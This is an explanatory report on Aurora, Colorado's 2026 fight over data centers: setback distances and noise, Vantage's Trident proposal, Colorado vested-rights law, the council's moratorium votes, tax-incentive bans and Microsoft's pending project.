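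Sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the first few hundred feet of separation reduce noise the most. They also make the most difference to views. The table uses simple geometry to show how a 60-foot building would look from each distance, and gives the area around a single home that each setback would close to data centers.

| Distance | Fall in noise, compared with 200 feet | Apparent height of building | Land closed around one home |
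|---|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | none | 17 degrees | 3 acres |
| 750 feet | 11 decibels | 5 degrees | 41 acres |
| 1,500 feet | 17 decibels | 2 degrees | 162 acres |
| 2,640 feet (half a mile) | 22 decibels | 1 degree | 503 acres |

Moving a data center from 200 to 750 feet from homes reduces the noise they receive about as much as moving it from 750 feet to half a mile, but the second step rules out twelve times as much land for data centers. Noise near a large site fades more slowly than the table shows because it comes from long rows of equipment. Walls, hills and wind also affect how much noise reaches homes.

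There is little field evidence on how data center noise changes with distance. Vilonen and colleagues cite measurements from Virginia's "Data Center Alley", where afternoon noise averaged 28.0 decibels in neighborhoods 200 feet from data centers and 22.3 decibels in neighborhoods two miles away. The difference is far smaller than the distances alone would predict, presumably because traffic and other background noise keep levels from falling further. Both levels are very quiet, yet residents in the area have filed complaints, and the researchers thought the low hum might affect well-being.

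Standard noise limits can miss that hum because Colorado law measures noise in A-weighted decibels, which discount low frequencies. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that this scale understates data center noise by more than 10 decibels. Low-frequency sound also passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound. Weld County, north of Denver, responded by adding a limit on a scale that gives more weight to low frequencies. If Aurora relied on a minimum distance from homes instead, it would reduce the hum without having to measure it, but nobody would know whether the distance was enough.

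Distance also dilutes the exhaust from diesel generators before it reaches homes, but it does not reduce the amount emitted, and wind can carry pollution well past any setback. Operators must test their generators regularly, and in 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency determined that they could also run them for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies under certain financial arrangements. Limits on testing hours, cleaner engines or batteries would reduce the exhaust itself.

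Landscape buffers can hide a building, but their trees and shrubs need water. For that reason, Wiles had earlier suggested dropping the landscaping requirements for data centers. In the resolution, Gardner asked for both less water use and more landscaping. Drought-tolerant plants or earth banks could meet both goals.

### Arguments for and against a fixed distance

Anyone can check a fixed setback on a map before construction starts, which is its main advantage. Aurora's noise rules depend on residents complaining and the city measuring the noise after the building is up. AI Now Institute's *Establish Setback Requirements* recommends a setback of at least half a mile from homes wherever a city must allow data centers next to a residential zone. The City of Tucson's *Draft Redline Code Amendment Large-Scale Data Centers* uses the same distance for homes and schools, and 1,000 feet for commercial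 and office zones.

A square 80-acre site, the size of the campus under construction in Aurora, is about 1,870 feet on each side. If houses stood along one edge, a 750-foot setback would leave 60 percent of the site for buildings, but a half-mile setback would leave none because it is longer than the site. In a city with houses scattered near its industrial zones, a half-mile setback could effectively ban data centers. Whether it would in Aurora depends on how much industrial land lies far from homes, and Wiles thought there was plenty.

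A single required distance also ignores differences in building size, as Coffman pointed out. An Indiana proposal, Rush County (2026), instead sorts data centers into tiers. The smallest, those under 50,000 square feet or 5 megawatts, would have to be at least 200 feet from homes. The proposal would also limit noise at the property line to 60 decibels by day and 45 at night, and allow generator tests only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. A rule based only on distance gives operators no credit for installing quieter equipment, but that equipment would make noise limits like these easier to meet.

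The effect of a setback also depends on where it is measured from. Aurora, Illinois, measures from the noisy equipment. The Daily Herald reports that rooftop chillers there must be at least 1,500 feet from the lot lines of homes, schools and hospitals, and ground-level chillers and generators at least 1,000 feet. A developer can then lose less land by putting offices or parking on the side facing the houses. A setback measured from the building's wall could leave generators closer to homes than the building is.

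None of these rules helps much if the houses are built after the data center. Eastern Aurora is growing fast, and a setback that applies only to data centers would let a homebuilder put new houses right beside one.

The evidence favors a moderate minimum distance, measured from the equipment and combined with noise limits that count low frequencies. It does not establish one correct distance, so the council still had room to disagree. A December proposal would bar data centers within 750 feet of residential zones and make them a conditional use up to half a mile away, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026).

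## The Trident data center proposal and the law on applications already filed

While the council argued over how far data centers should be from homes, residents of northeast Aurora learned that Vantage Data Centers wanted to build one near their homes, a project it called Trident. The city was already reviewing the application. Colorado law generally protects an application from rules that a city adopts later, so new setbacks or a moratorium might have come too late to affect Trident.

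### The project

Vantage proposed a pair of two-story buildings at 23001 East 48th Avenue, near the E-470 highway. *Vantage*, an entry in Baxtel's trade directory of data centers, lists their combined size as about 860,000 square feet on a 108-acre lot, Xcel Energy as the power supplier, and 2028 as the planned year for the first building. In October 2026, the city was still reviewing the site plan (case DA-1707-46), the detailed layout a developer submits for approval.

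Sources disagree on the project's size. Voltgrid News' *Microsoft Aurora Data Center* (2026) gives 1.5 million square feet on the same 108 acres, a figure from The Denver Gazette, which cited Vantage's filings with the city. Vantage may have changed its plans, or the larger figure may include later construction. Baxtel also lists a Vantage "CO2 Expansion" half a mile from the first building, but doesn't describe it. If the floor space were split evenly over two floors, the buildings would have covered about 10 acres using the smaller figure and 17 using the larger.

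Baxtel gives no power capacity for Trident, but a nearby campus allows a rough estimate. The directory lists QTS's Aurora campus, less than four miles away, at 80 acres. The Center Square described an unnamed 177-megawatt campus of the same size, which is probably QTS's, although another report put QTS's campus at 65 acres. If Vantage had used as much power per acre, Trident would have needed about 240 megawatts, as much as the Pueblo steel mill can draw. The true figure could be very different, because power per acre varies widely between data centers.

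Backup generators at large data centers often produce 2 to 3 megawatts each, so a 240-megawatt site with full diesel backup would need roughly 80 to 120, plus spares. Under Aurora's water standards, Trident would probably have used little water for cooling. Fan and compressor noise and generator exhaust were likely to matter more to the neighbors.

The 750-foot buffer that the council considered in December would not necessarily have kept a project like Trident off the 108-acre lot, which was large enough for Vantage to set its buildings back from homes. If the lot were square, each side would be about 2,170 feet long, and a 750-foot setback from houses along one edge would leave about 71 acres. That is several times the area the buildings would have covered, though a data center also needs room for electrical equipment, roads and drainage. The other part of the proposal, which would make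 data centers a conditional use up to half a mile from residential zones, would have covered the whole lot and given neighbors a public hearing.

### What the neighbors objected to

Nearby neighborhoods include The Reserve at Green Valley Ranch, a community for people aged 55 and over. On 28 September, Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora neighbors plan to flood City Council Monday* (2026) reported that neighbors planned to protest the "massive" data center at that night's council meeting.

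One speaker at the meeting hoped the council members would not be "betrayed by developers and government officials" when they themselves retired, Harford (2026) reported in *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*. The speaker seems to have expected something else on the land, but the remark does not establish what anyone had promised.

If a homebuilder misled buyers about the land next door, their claim would be against the builder, and the city could not reject Vantage's site plan for that reason alone. If the city failed to give a notice that its code required, opponents could challenge a later approval. Someone could also have felt betrayed even though everyone followed the rules, because the zoning code allowed data centers in several kinds of zones and few homebuyers check what uses are allowed on every nearby lot.

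Residents formed a nonprofit called Join Unite to fight Trident. After Vantage gave up the site in November, members asked for clearer information about a second proposal, from Microsoft. Dan Bergander wanted a "Reader's Digest version" of the company's site plan and asked whether the building would be the first of five, according to Focal News. The request for clearer information was reasonable because the published figures for Trident differ by 640,000 square feet, more than the size of Microsoft's whole building.

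### Coffman's change of position

On 5 October, a week after the protest, Mayor Mike Coffman sought to halt Trident. Harford (2026), in *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project*, presented the move as a response to public backlash. Coffman wanted to stop the project "regardless of the litigation risk" from the developer.

In August, Coffman cast the deciding vote against Amy Wiles's moratorium and backed Curtis Gardner's plan instead, citing its short timeline. By 5 October, the city manager's deadline had passed, but the council had not agreed on specific setbacks.

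It is tempting to conclude that Coffman's August vote let Trident through. Whether it did depends on when Vantage filed its application:

- **Before 10 August:** Wiles's pause would not have applied to projects already under review, so a yes vote from Coffman would have made no difference to Trident.
- **After 10 August:** a pause that took effect immediately could have kept the application out, and Coffman's vote could have been decisive.

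In June, the city counted five data centers in its development process. If Trident was one of them, the first case applies. Residents' anger in late September doesn't show when the developer filed the application, because they may have learned about it long afterward.

Coffman's new position also went further than Wiles's proposal. Wiles wanted to pause future applications, which carries little legal risk, while Coffman wanted to stop a project the city was already reviewing. The mayor could not do this alone, so the council or the officials who decided on site plans would have had to act.

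The phrase "litigation risk" was Coffman's assessment. It is not evidence that Vantage had threatened to sue, or that it would have won.

### Which rules apply to an application

Colorado's vested rights statute, in title 24, article 68 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, protects developers at two stages. Only the second stage creates a vested right in the strict sense, which is a right to build under the approved plan even if the rules later change.

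The first stage begins when a developer submits an application. Under section 24-68-102.5, a local government must judge an application for a "site specific development plan" only by the laws in effect on the day it receives the application. Such a plan describes with reasonable certainty what the developer will build on a particular piece of land and how intensively. It can be a subdivision plat (a map that divides land into lots) or a conditional use plan, but not a rough sketch plan or final construction drawings.

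This protection locks in the rules that apply to an application but does not guarantee approval. If Trident's proposal violated a noise limit, water standard or zoning rule already in effect, the city could reject it or require changes. The city had more discretion if data centers were a conditional use on this lot.

The second stage begins when the local government approves the plan after public notice and a hearing. The developer then has a vested right, normally for three years, although the two sides can agree on a longer period. Under section 24-68-105, the local government can't use new zoning or land use rules to block or delay the project during that time, with these exceptions:

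- The landowner consents.
- Someone discovers a serious hazard on or near the site that nobody could reasonably have found before the approval.
- The local government compensates the landowner for costs incurred after the approval.

General building, fire and electrical codes continue to apply even if they change.

Trident's own site plan was at the first stage in October. Large developments such as Windler, however, often have earlier approvals or agreements that carry their own vested rights. If one of these covered data centers on this lot, Vantage's position would have been stronger. Under the statute, each local government identifies which of its approvals create vested rights. A site plan like Trident's fits the general description, but the details would depend on Aurora's code and any agreement for Windler.

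Aurora is a home-rule city, but these rules probably would still have applied to it. Home-rule cities have wide authority over local matters, but the legislature declared vested property rights a matter of statewide concern, and state law normally prevails on such matters. Courts treat such a declaration as strong evidence but decide for themselves whether a matter is of statewide concern.

### Two applications, one before and one after a moratorium

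Suppose a city allows data centers 400 feet from homes. On 1 December, it stops accepting applications for new ones. The following June, it adopts a 750-foot setback and ends the pause. Two developers want to build identical data centers 400 feet from homes:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Submits an application | 1 October | 15 December |
| Moratorium in effect that day | no | yes |
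| What the city does during the pause | continues its review | refuses the application |
| Required distance from homes | 400 feet | 750 feet, after filing again in June |
| Can build the original design | yes, if it meets the October rules | no |

The October rules still apply to Developer A even if the city doesn't decide until July. After approval, A normally has three years of vested rights. If A waits longer than that without an extension, the new setback could apply.

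Developer B has few grounds to object, because local governments in Colorado can impose temporary moratoriums. In *Droste v. Board of County Commissioners* (2007), the Colorado Supreme Court upheld a ten-month moratorium on land use applications in Pitkin County. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month halt to development around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation, although a court could still find that a particular moratorium required it.

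If the moratorium let the city accept B's application in December and only postponed the decision, B could argue in June that the December rules, including the 400-foot distance, still governed the application. A city that wants its new rules to cover everyone who applies during a pause should refuse applications as well as withhold approvals.

The filing date for Microsoft's project near the Trident site could be the original filing in October, the revision of 20 November or the start of the city's review on 23 November. The company also filed a subdivision plat in October. All of these steps came before the council's vote on the moratorium, so the statute favors Microsoft whichever date counts, provided that the October filing or the revised version was a valid application.

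However, Aurora's moratorium exempts applications that the city had already "accepted", while the statute refers to the date of submission. Voltgrid News found no statement from the city on whether it had accepted Microsoft's application before the pause. If the statute protected an application only once the city accepted it, a city could wait for a developer to file, adopt new rules and then apply them to that application. A court would probably resist that reading, at least for an application that was complete when submitted.

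### Whether a moratorium could have stopped Trident

The moratoriums that the council considered could not have stopped Trident once the city had accepted its application. The version the council adopted in November exempted projects with accepted applications, as earlier proposals had, and Voltgrid News notes that Sentinel Colorado named Trident as one of them. Residents who wanted a moratorium could reasonably hope that it would prevent similar projects in the future.

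The council could have tried to write a moratorium that covered pending applications. Under an exception in Section 24-68-102.5, a local government can apply a new law to pending applications when the law is "necessary for the immediate preservation of public health and safety". Aurora would have had to show, possibly in court, that applying the moratorium to Trident met this test.

The drought and the diesel generators were the best arguments for treating the proposal as an emergency, but neither fits the word "immediate" very well. Aurora's reservoirs were well below half full, and dozens of generators beside a community of older people would raise a real health concern. But Trident had no approval and was not due to open until 2028. City and state rules already covered evaporative cooling and generator pollution, and the council had not treated Aurora's existing data centers as an emergency.

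The city could have asked the court to defer to the council. Colorado's constitution uses almost the same phrase for state laws that are exempt from referendum, and courts have long let the legislature decide whether a law qualifies. That precedent is less useful to a city here, because the statute limits what local governments can do to landowners and would offer little protection if a council could escape the limit by declaring an emergency. On the available facts, Vantage had the better argument, but the exception was open to enough dispute that the outcome was uncertain.

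A narrower safety rule would have been easier to defend than a complete halt. For example, the council could have limited generator testing at every data center, including existing ones, on days with poor air quality. This rule would have addressed a specific danger, but Vantage could still have built Trident.

### What a lawsuit could have cost Aurora

The risk depended on how the city tried to stop the project. If it had rejected the site plan under the existing rules, Vantage would have had 28 days to ask a state district court to review the decision. The court would have considered whether the city applied the right rules and had evidence for its findings. Residents' testimony about noise or traffic could count as evidence if it was relevant to those rules, but the city would still have needed a reason in the code to reject the plan, however many people opposed it.

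If Trident had come before the council, Vantage could have argued that Coffman's public stand showed he had already made up his mind and should not take part in the decision. When a council decides on a single application after a hearing, its members act somewhat like judges and must consider the evidence fairly. General political statements about data centers carry much less risk of such a challenge.

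If the city had instead applied an unlawful moratorium to Trident, the most likely remedy would have been a court order to resume the review under the old rules. That would have meant legal fees and delay, and the project might still have gone ahead. A large damages award seems less likely because Vantage did not yet have an approval, unless an earlier agreement for Windler gave it one.

Stopping Trident after an approval would have cost the city more, but the statute limits the compensation owed. For example, a developer might spend $5 million on design, financing fees and site preparation after the city approves its plan. If the city then changes the rules to prevent a data center there, and the land loses $30 million in value as a result, the city must pay the $5 million plus interest under the statute, but not the $30 million. The developer could still claim under the state or federal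 constitution that the city had taken its property, but that is harder to prove when the land has other profitable uses.

Aurora therefore had a financial reason to act before it approved the site plan, and to negotiate instead of imposing a halt. If Vantage agreed to leave, nobody would have to test the emergency exception in court. But the law protected Vantage's application only for one plan on one piece of land. To build elsewhere, the company would have had to file a new application under the rules in effect at that time. That gave it a reason to ask the council in October to hold off on a moratorium and new regulations while it looked for another site, a request reported in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium* (Harford, 2026).

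## 26 October 2026: the moratorium fails and residents shout "shame"

Vantage made its request while Mayor Mike Coffman was trying to win a majority for a moratorium. On 15 October, ten days after he sought to halt Trident, Coffman called a special meeting for the council to reconsider a moratorium. Harford credited Amy Wiles with proposing it, to give the city time to write new rules.

The council's data center votes in 2026 all fell on the second or fourth Monday of a month, so its next regular meeting was probably on 26 October. Colorado's open meetings law requires only 24 hours' public notice, so the council could have voted a week or more earlier at a special meeting. A few days can matter because developers who expect a moratorium have a reason to file applications before it starts.

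Five council members had supported Wiles's resolution in August, so with his own vote Mayor Coffman appeared to have six, enough to pass an ordinary measure. But on 19 October he canceled the meeting, according to Harford (2026), in *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*. "Without their votes, the passage of an indefinite data center moratorium is unlikely," Coffman said.

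If the five August supporters had all been ready to vote the same way, Coffman would not have needed anyone else. Either he had lost the support of at least one of them, someone could not attend, or the measure needed more than six votes.

One possible reason is that the October moratorium was indefinite. Wiles had originally settled on six months as a compromise, and a council member could support a six-month pause but object to one with no end date. But reports conflict on how long the August pause was, and if it was also indefinite, all five had already voted for a pause with no end date.

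### Vantage asks the city to wait

Three days after the cancellation, Harford reported that Vantage wanted the city to hold off on a moratorium or new regulations while the company looked for another site. The request suggests that Vantage was considering other land in Aurora, since the city's rules would not affect a site elsewhere.

Coffman refused, saying he would not support "any delays" to an indefinite moratorium or to the regulations needed to ensure that "we never have another Trident situation again". On 5 October he had wanted to stop Trident itself, whatever the legal risk. This statement was about preventing similar projects, and a moratorium was much better suited to that than to stopping Trident.

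Refusing Vantage could also have made Trident harder to remove, because the company's legal protection covered only its application at Windler. Suppose Vantage found another site in Aurora and was ready to apply there in December. The council's choices in the fall would have affected the company, and its new neighbors, in different ways:

| What the council does before December | Can Vantage apply at the new site? | Distance from homes at the new site |
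|---|---|---|
| Delays both the moratorium and new rules | yes | no specific setback |
| Adopts a setback but delays the moratorium | yes | the new setback applies |
| Adopts a moratorium with no exception for Vantage | no, until the pause ends | depends on the rules adopted by then |

Vantage asked for the first option, which would have given it the most freedom but could have moved the same dispute to another neighborhood. The second option would have let the company leave Windler while protecting people near the new site. Under the third, Vantage could have stayed at Windler, waited or left Aurora, and the protected application would have made staying more attractive.

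The city could also have negotiated an exception, such as agreeing to review a project at a more suitable site if Vantage withdrew its application at Windler. Without such an agreement, the city would have delayed its rules in return for a search that might not find another site. Two weeks later, nobody had yet decided to relocate the project, according to a statement quoted in *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs* (Harford, 2026).

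Vantage gave up the site later in November, which suggests that its search was serious. Its withdrawal doesn't show whether Coffman was right to refuse a delay. The company may have left because it still had room to negotiate, or because pressure from residents and the mayor kept growing.

### The vote and the residents' reaction

The council rejected the moratorium on 26 October as residents called out "shame". Harford reported that neighbors cheered when Gary Zimmerman said, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us." He blamed the whole council, though some members, including Coffman, had called for a moratorium.

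The moratorium probably would not have stopped Trident, because the city was already reviewing that application. But people in northeast Aurora had reason to worry about the next project, and Microsoft applied that same month to build near the Trident site. Zimmerman's complaint was therefore reasonable, although a moratorium passed that night might not have covered Microsoft's application either.

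In August, The Center Square had reported that some people were willing to accept closed-loop cooling as a compromise, while some Aurora residents rejected it and wanted an outright ban on data centers. An indefinite moratorium would have come closer to a ban than a six-month pause would, at least until the council agreed on rules.

### How a moratorium could fail with the mayor in favor

Coffman had broken the tie against Wiles's measure in August, as Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban* reported. If everyone else had voted the same way in October, the mayor's change of position would have been enough to pass a moratorium. The table assumes that Coffman supported the October measure, that the five members who opposed Wiles's resolution voted no again, and that the mayor votes only to make or break a tie:

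| The five August supporters in October | Members' vote | With Coffman | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote yes | 5–5 | 6–5 | passes if six votes are enough |
| One is absent | 4–5 | 5–5 | fails on a tie |
| One votes no | 4–6 | no tie to make or break | fails |

A single absence could therefore have defeated the moratorium. The results in the table would be the same if Coffman could vote on every measure. In that case, if one August supporter voted no, the count would be five to six.

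The moratorium could also have failed with all six in favor if it needed a larger majority. Many cities require extra votes for an emergency ordinance, which takes effect sooner than an ordinary one. Wiles's August measure was an emergency resolution, but resolutions and ordinances can have different voting requirements.

Coffman's public statements make clear that his position has changed since August, but the defeat does not show whether anyone else changed sides. The residents' protests had helped to persuade the mayor but had not produced a dependable majority on the council.

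### The case for a moratorium in October

The argument for a pause had grown stronger since August. Coffman was counting on quick rules then, but 77 days later the council still had not settled the setback dispute that Sentinel Colorado reported in September.

Applicants could lock in the existing rules by filing during this delay. A pause would have prevented this without requiring the council to choose a distance first.

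It would also have allowed time for the closer look at noise that Gianina Horton had called for when she spoke to Denver7 in August. Useful measurements would have to cover different times of day, and ideally different seasons, because cooling equipment works hardest in hot weather. A 35-day deadline left little time for such measurements.

Opponents could reply that the council should pass a setback instead. Both measures would normally need six votes, and an ordinary moratorium ordinance would take just as long to come into force. A setback would also directly address the neighbors' main concern, while a pause would only postpone the decision.

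That reply would have been persuasive if the council had been close to agreeing on a distance. Members who wanted a 500-foot setback and members who wanted half a mile could both vote for a pause, but they could not both get their preferred distance. The council could have adopted a modest setback immediately and increased it later, although projects filed in between would have had to meet only the smaller distance.

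### The case against

A moratorium could have set off the rush of applications it was meant to prevent. If a member had introduced an ordinary ordinance on 26 October and the council had passed it at the next regular meeting, on 9 November, it could not have taken effect before 9 December. Developers would have had more than six weeks' notice. Microsoft's October application and its November revision would both have come before the pause began.

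An emergency measure would have avoided most of this problem by leaving developers less time to file ahead of the new rules.

The lack of an end date was a more serious weakness. In its 2002 decision on Lake Tahoe, the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". The Court did not set a one-year limit, and an indefinite pause might have lasted only a few months. But the council had already struggled to agree on setbacks, and without a deadline it could have left developers waiting much longer.

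Supporters could have answered this objection by adding an expiration date and letting the council vote on an extension if it needed one. Landowners would have known when they could expect to apply, and the council would have had more pressure to finish its rules. The moratorium that passed in November had an expiration date.

A moratorium might also have affected Vantage's search for a site, but that was a better reason to make an exception than to accept applications from every developer. A short moratorium that took effect immediately, had an end date and let Vantage move to a suitable site would have met the strongest objections. It would still have needed six votes, and possibly more if the council treated it as an emergency.

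### What the rejection left in place

A developer who applied on 27 October still had to follow the city's limits on water use, its noise rules and its restrictions on where data centers could go. The September ban on evaporative cooling also applied if it had taken effect by then. But the city required no specific setback between data centers and homes, and the developer did not have to wait for the council to agree on one.

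Rejecting the moratorium did not change Trident's status either, and the project still needed city approval. Baxtel listed its site plan as still under city review in October, so Vantage could keep seeking approval at Windler while it looked for other land.

By 6 November, Mayor Coffman was again pursuing a moratorium, Harford reported, amid calls for new regulations and a ban on tax breaks for data centers.

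## November 2026: another defeat, then a moratorium until September 2027

On 9 November, two weeks after the October rejection, supporters of a moratorium tried again and failed. Harford called it a "failed push", which could mean that the council voted it down or that it never reached a vote. A ban on tax incentives for data centers advanced that night. Ordinances come before the council twice, so the ban probably still needed a second vote.

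### How a sales and use tax incentive works

Aurora charges sales tax on goods sold in the city and use tax on goods that a company buys elsewhere, without paying the city's sales tax, and then uses in Aurora. Without the use tax, a data center operator could avoid the city's tax by ordering its servers from another state. Operators replace servers every few years, so these taxes can keep bringing in money long after construction ends.

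Suppose a company buys $200 million of servers for a data center in Aurora, where the tax rate is 3.75 percent, and the city has agreed to return half the tax:

| | No incentive | 50 percent rebate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax the company pays | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Amount the city returns | none | $3.75 million |
| Amount the city keeps | $7.5 million | $3.75 million |

At the city's tax rate, QTS would reach the $19 million cap on its own rebate after buying about $840 million of taxable goods if the highest rebate rate applied, or $1.27 billion if the lowest did.

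The rebate in the example costs the city $3.75 million if the company would have come to Aurora anyway, and gains it $3.75 million if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Counting only this tax, a 50 percent rebate therefore pays off on average only if the chance that it brought the company to Aurora is above 50 percent. For a 60 percent rebate, the chance must be above 60 percent.

Other taxes lower that threshold. If the same data center also brought the city $2.5 million in property and other taxes, the 50 percent rebate would need only a 38 percent chance of being decisive. The cost of roads and city services would raise the threshold. CBRE attributes developers' interest in Aurora to its available land and power, which suggests that many of them had good reasons to come without a rebate.

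The state had considered a much larger incentive, House Bill 1030, which would have exempted data center construction from sales and use tax for 20 to 30 years, according to Construction Owners' *Denver weighs data center moratorium*. Legislative staff estimated that it would cost the state at least $29 million a year, equal to the state's 2.9 percent tax on $1 billion of purchases. The bill failed in the spring. A city ban could not have blocked it, because Aurora controls only its own taxes.

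### Whether a ban on incentives changes anything

Alison Coombs, who had supported a moratorium in August, objected that council members "already have the ability to vote on every sales and use tax incentive".

The objection is correct about the council's powers, since a majority that dislikes a rebate can vote against it and a later majority that wants one can repeal the ban. But a ban could still keep companies from planning around a rebate, and city staff from spending months negotiating one, before a vote. Repealing an ordinance also takes two votes and published notice, which gives residents time to object.

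However, the city would lose a bargaining tool. It could not impose new setbacks on an application that state law protected, but it could offer a developer a rebate in return for quieter equipment or a different site. Such an offer would have been useful in the dispute over Trident, though it might also have encouraged other developers to propose data centers beside homes and wait for a rebate.

The case for a ban is strongest if Aurora expects plenty of developers to come without help. Otherwise, Coombs's approach would leave the city more options, provided the council is willing to reject bad deals. A ban would not change how much property tax data centers pay, and it would probably leave the existing agreement with QTS in place.

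### The proposals for the next vote

Nine days after the failed attempt, the council had another moratorium and a rule on relocating Trident to consider, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026).

The relocation rule was probably an exception that would let Vantage apply at another site in Aurora during the moratorium.

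The details of such a rule would matter to people near the new site. If the rule exempted Trident only from the pause, the city could review the project there under whatever setback it had adopted by then. If it also exempted Trident from new regulations, Vantage could build under the old rules, perhaps just as close to someone else's home. The first version would let Vantage leave Windler without moving the problem to another neighborhood.

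Vantage had not publicly committed to leaving. "No decision has been made to relocate the project," said Mark Freeman, who handles the company's press inquiries. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Vantage Data Centers to Invest $2 Billion* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) lists him as Vantage's contact.

Sentinel Colorado included this statement in its 18 November report, but Harford had already published it on 6 November, so it is good evidence of the company's position before the 9 November meeting but weaker evidence of its position two weeks later. The statement is also consistent with the search that Vantage described in October, since a company can look at other sites without deciding to move.

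### The moratorium of 23 November

The council adopted the moratorium on 23 November. It runs through September 2027, a little over ten months. Amy Wiles had originally wanted six months, and in October Mayor Mike Coffman had sought an indefinite pause.

The end date removed one of the main objections to the October proposal and kept the pause shorter than the one year that the U.S. Supreme Court had mentioned in the Lake Tahoe case.

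The measure exempted applications that the city had already accepted, which suggests that it would mainly affect new proposals, although Focal News described it as a pause on data center construction. If so, a developer with an exempt application could still obtain approval and build during the pause, and QTS could continue work on its campus.

The moratorium's start date is less clear. If it was an ordinary ordinance introduced on 23 November, the council would have had to vote again, probably at its next regular meeting on 14 December. The pause could then not have started before 13 January 2027, which would have given developers more than seven weeks to file. But by 1 December Harford was already referring to a "new Aurora moratorium", so the council may have used an emergency measure or another form that took effect sooner.

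The form also affects what can be inferred about the votes. Coffman and the five members who had supported a pause in August made six, enough for an ordinary measure. There are two main ways the result could have changed between October and November:

- **The August supporters came back together.** If the October measure failed because one of them was absent or voted no, that person's vote could have been enough to pass the November measure. Nobody who had opposed Wiles in August needed to change sides.
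- **An August opponent joined them.** If the November measure needed more than six votes, at least one of Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Curtis Gardner, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson must have supported it.

A hesitant member now had several sensible reasons to vote yes. The pause had an end date, Vantage was ready to leave Windler, and the council still had not agreed on a setback after more than three months of work. The result alone does not show which of these mattered.

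Mayor Coffman treated the outcome as the residents' victory. "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed," he said, according to Harford.

### The rules the city has to finish

The moratorium gives the city time to write rules, but the usable time is shorter than ten months. If the council keeps meeting on the second and fourth Mondays, and passes the rules as an ordinary ordinance, these are the latest dates that would put them in force before the pause ends:

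1. **9 August 2027:** a member introduces the ordinance.
2. **16 August:** the city publishes the full text.
3. **23 August:** the council holds its final vote.
4. **31 August:** the city publishes the ordinance again, by reference.
5. **30 September:** the rules take effect as the moratorium ends.

The first of these dates falls almost exactly a year after the council rejected Wiles's resolution. Zoning changes normally go to the city's planning commission before the council, so the staff would need a draft by early summer.

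Missing the deadline could undo much of the moratorium's benefit. If the moratorium expired on 30 September and the new setback took effect on 1 November, a developer who filed in October could ask the city to apply the old rules. Many developers might have plans ready after waiting ten months. A short extension would prevent this, but it would need another majority vote just before the November election.

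The council was also considering more than setbacks. The Denver Focal's *Aurora City Council Weighs New Data Center Rules After Vantage Withdraws Plans* (2026) reported on 25 November that members would probably consider these subjects:

- where developers can build data centers
- how operators disclose and offset their use of energy and water
- what benefits developers should provide to the community

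The city had not finished the details or announced a timetable. In August, Wiles had wanted public reporting of energy and water use but had not expected the majority to accept it. Such reporting should be fairly easy to adopt, because the city can ask for figures without trying to regulate Xcel's power supply.

An offset rule would need more careful drafting. A data center could offset its water use by paying to replace water-intensive lawns elsewhere in Aurora, which would save water in the same system. But offsetting its electricity use by buying credits from a distant wind farm would not relieve a shortage of power lines near the site, and would do little for people worried about their bills.

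The law limits which community benefits a city can require from a developer. A city can require a developer to pay for a road or sewer that its project makes necessary. But the U.S. Supreme Court has ruled that conditions on a building permit must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. Aurora would have a stronger case for requiring a sound wall beside a data center than for requiring a recreation center across town.

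By early December, members had a specific proposal to discuss, a 750-foot buffer. This was progress on the question that had divided them in September.

### Vantage leaves Windler

Harford reported that Vantage gave up the Trident site because of community concerns about the nearby neighborhoods. The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026), which relied on a report by 9News, instead linked the withdrawal to pressure over energy use and transparency. Harford's explanation is more convincing because it matches what the neighbors had been protesting about since September, and because The Denver Focal's article omitted even the project's location and size.

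Vantage almost certainly decided to relocate before the council voted. Focal News reported that the company had agreed to move while the council was still "poised" to impose a moratorium. Tara Miller, a member of the residents' group Join Unite, remembered the news in the same order. She said "We were so excited to hear that Vantage had decided to move", and was also pleased that a moratorium "was being passed".

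Coffman's remark also suggests that he knew Vantage was leaving. In Harford's report of the vote, which was online by 7:26 that evening, the mayor was already saying that the "nightmare" was over. The moratorium exempted Trident, so it could not have ended the neighbors' fight by itself.

The Denver Focal reported the withdrawal the next day, but it may not have happened that day. Agreeing to relocate and formally withdrawing an application are separate steps, so the withdrawal could have followed the vote even though the decision to relocate came before it.

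Vantage acted before the council passed a moratorium, so the vote cannot have caused its decision. The company could still have acted because it expected a moratorium. If it wanted another site in Aurora, it had a reason to settle the terms of its move before the city stopped accepting new applications. Protests and the mayor's public opposition could also have changed its plans without any vote. Harford's account supports the neighbors' role most directly, but it does not separate the effect of their protests from the effect of the rules they wanted.

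The future of the land depends on whether Vantage formally withdrew its application or only stopped work on it. If Vantage formally withdrew, it gave up the protection of the old rules. Another developer would then have to file a new application, and the moratorium would delay a new data center there until at least October 2027. If Vantage only stopped work, the old rules might still apply to its application. Neighbors therefore have good reason to ask the city whether the case is closed, as well as whether Vantage plans to build.

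### How Microsoft's project could go ahead

Residents of northeast Aurora were only briefly relieved before they learned that Microsoft planned to build a data center near 56th Avenue. It would be less than half the size of Trident, even by the smaller of the two published estimates of Trident's size. Microsoft owns the land, according to Focal News, so it does not need to buy it before building.

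Microsoft had applied in October, before the vote, so its project could probably go ahead under either the moratorium's exemption for accepted applications or the state's protection for pending ones.

Coffman had been calling for a pause since mid-October, so Microsoft may have hurried to beat the moratorium. But a site plan of this size takes months to prepare, so work on the October application must have begun well before then. The November revision could have been a response to the city's comments or an attempt to complete the application in time. Microsoft did not respond to Focal News' request for comment.

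Being exempt from the moratorium does not exempt the project from everything else. The table assumes that Microsoft's October application was valid:

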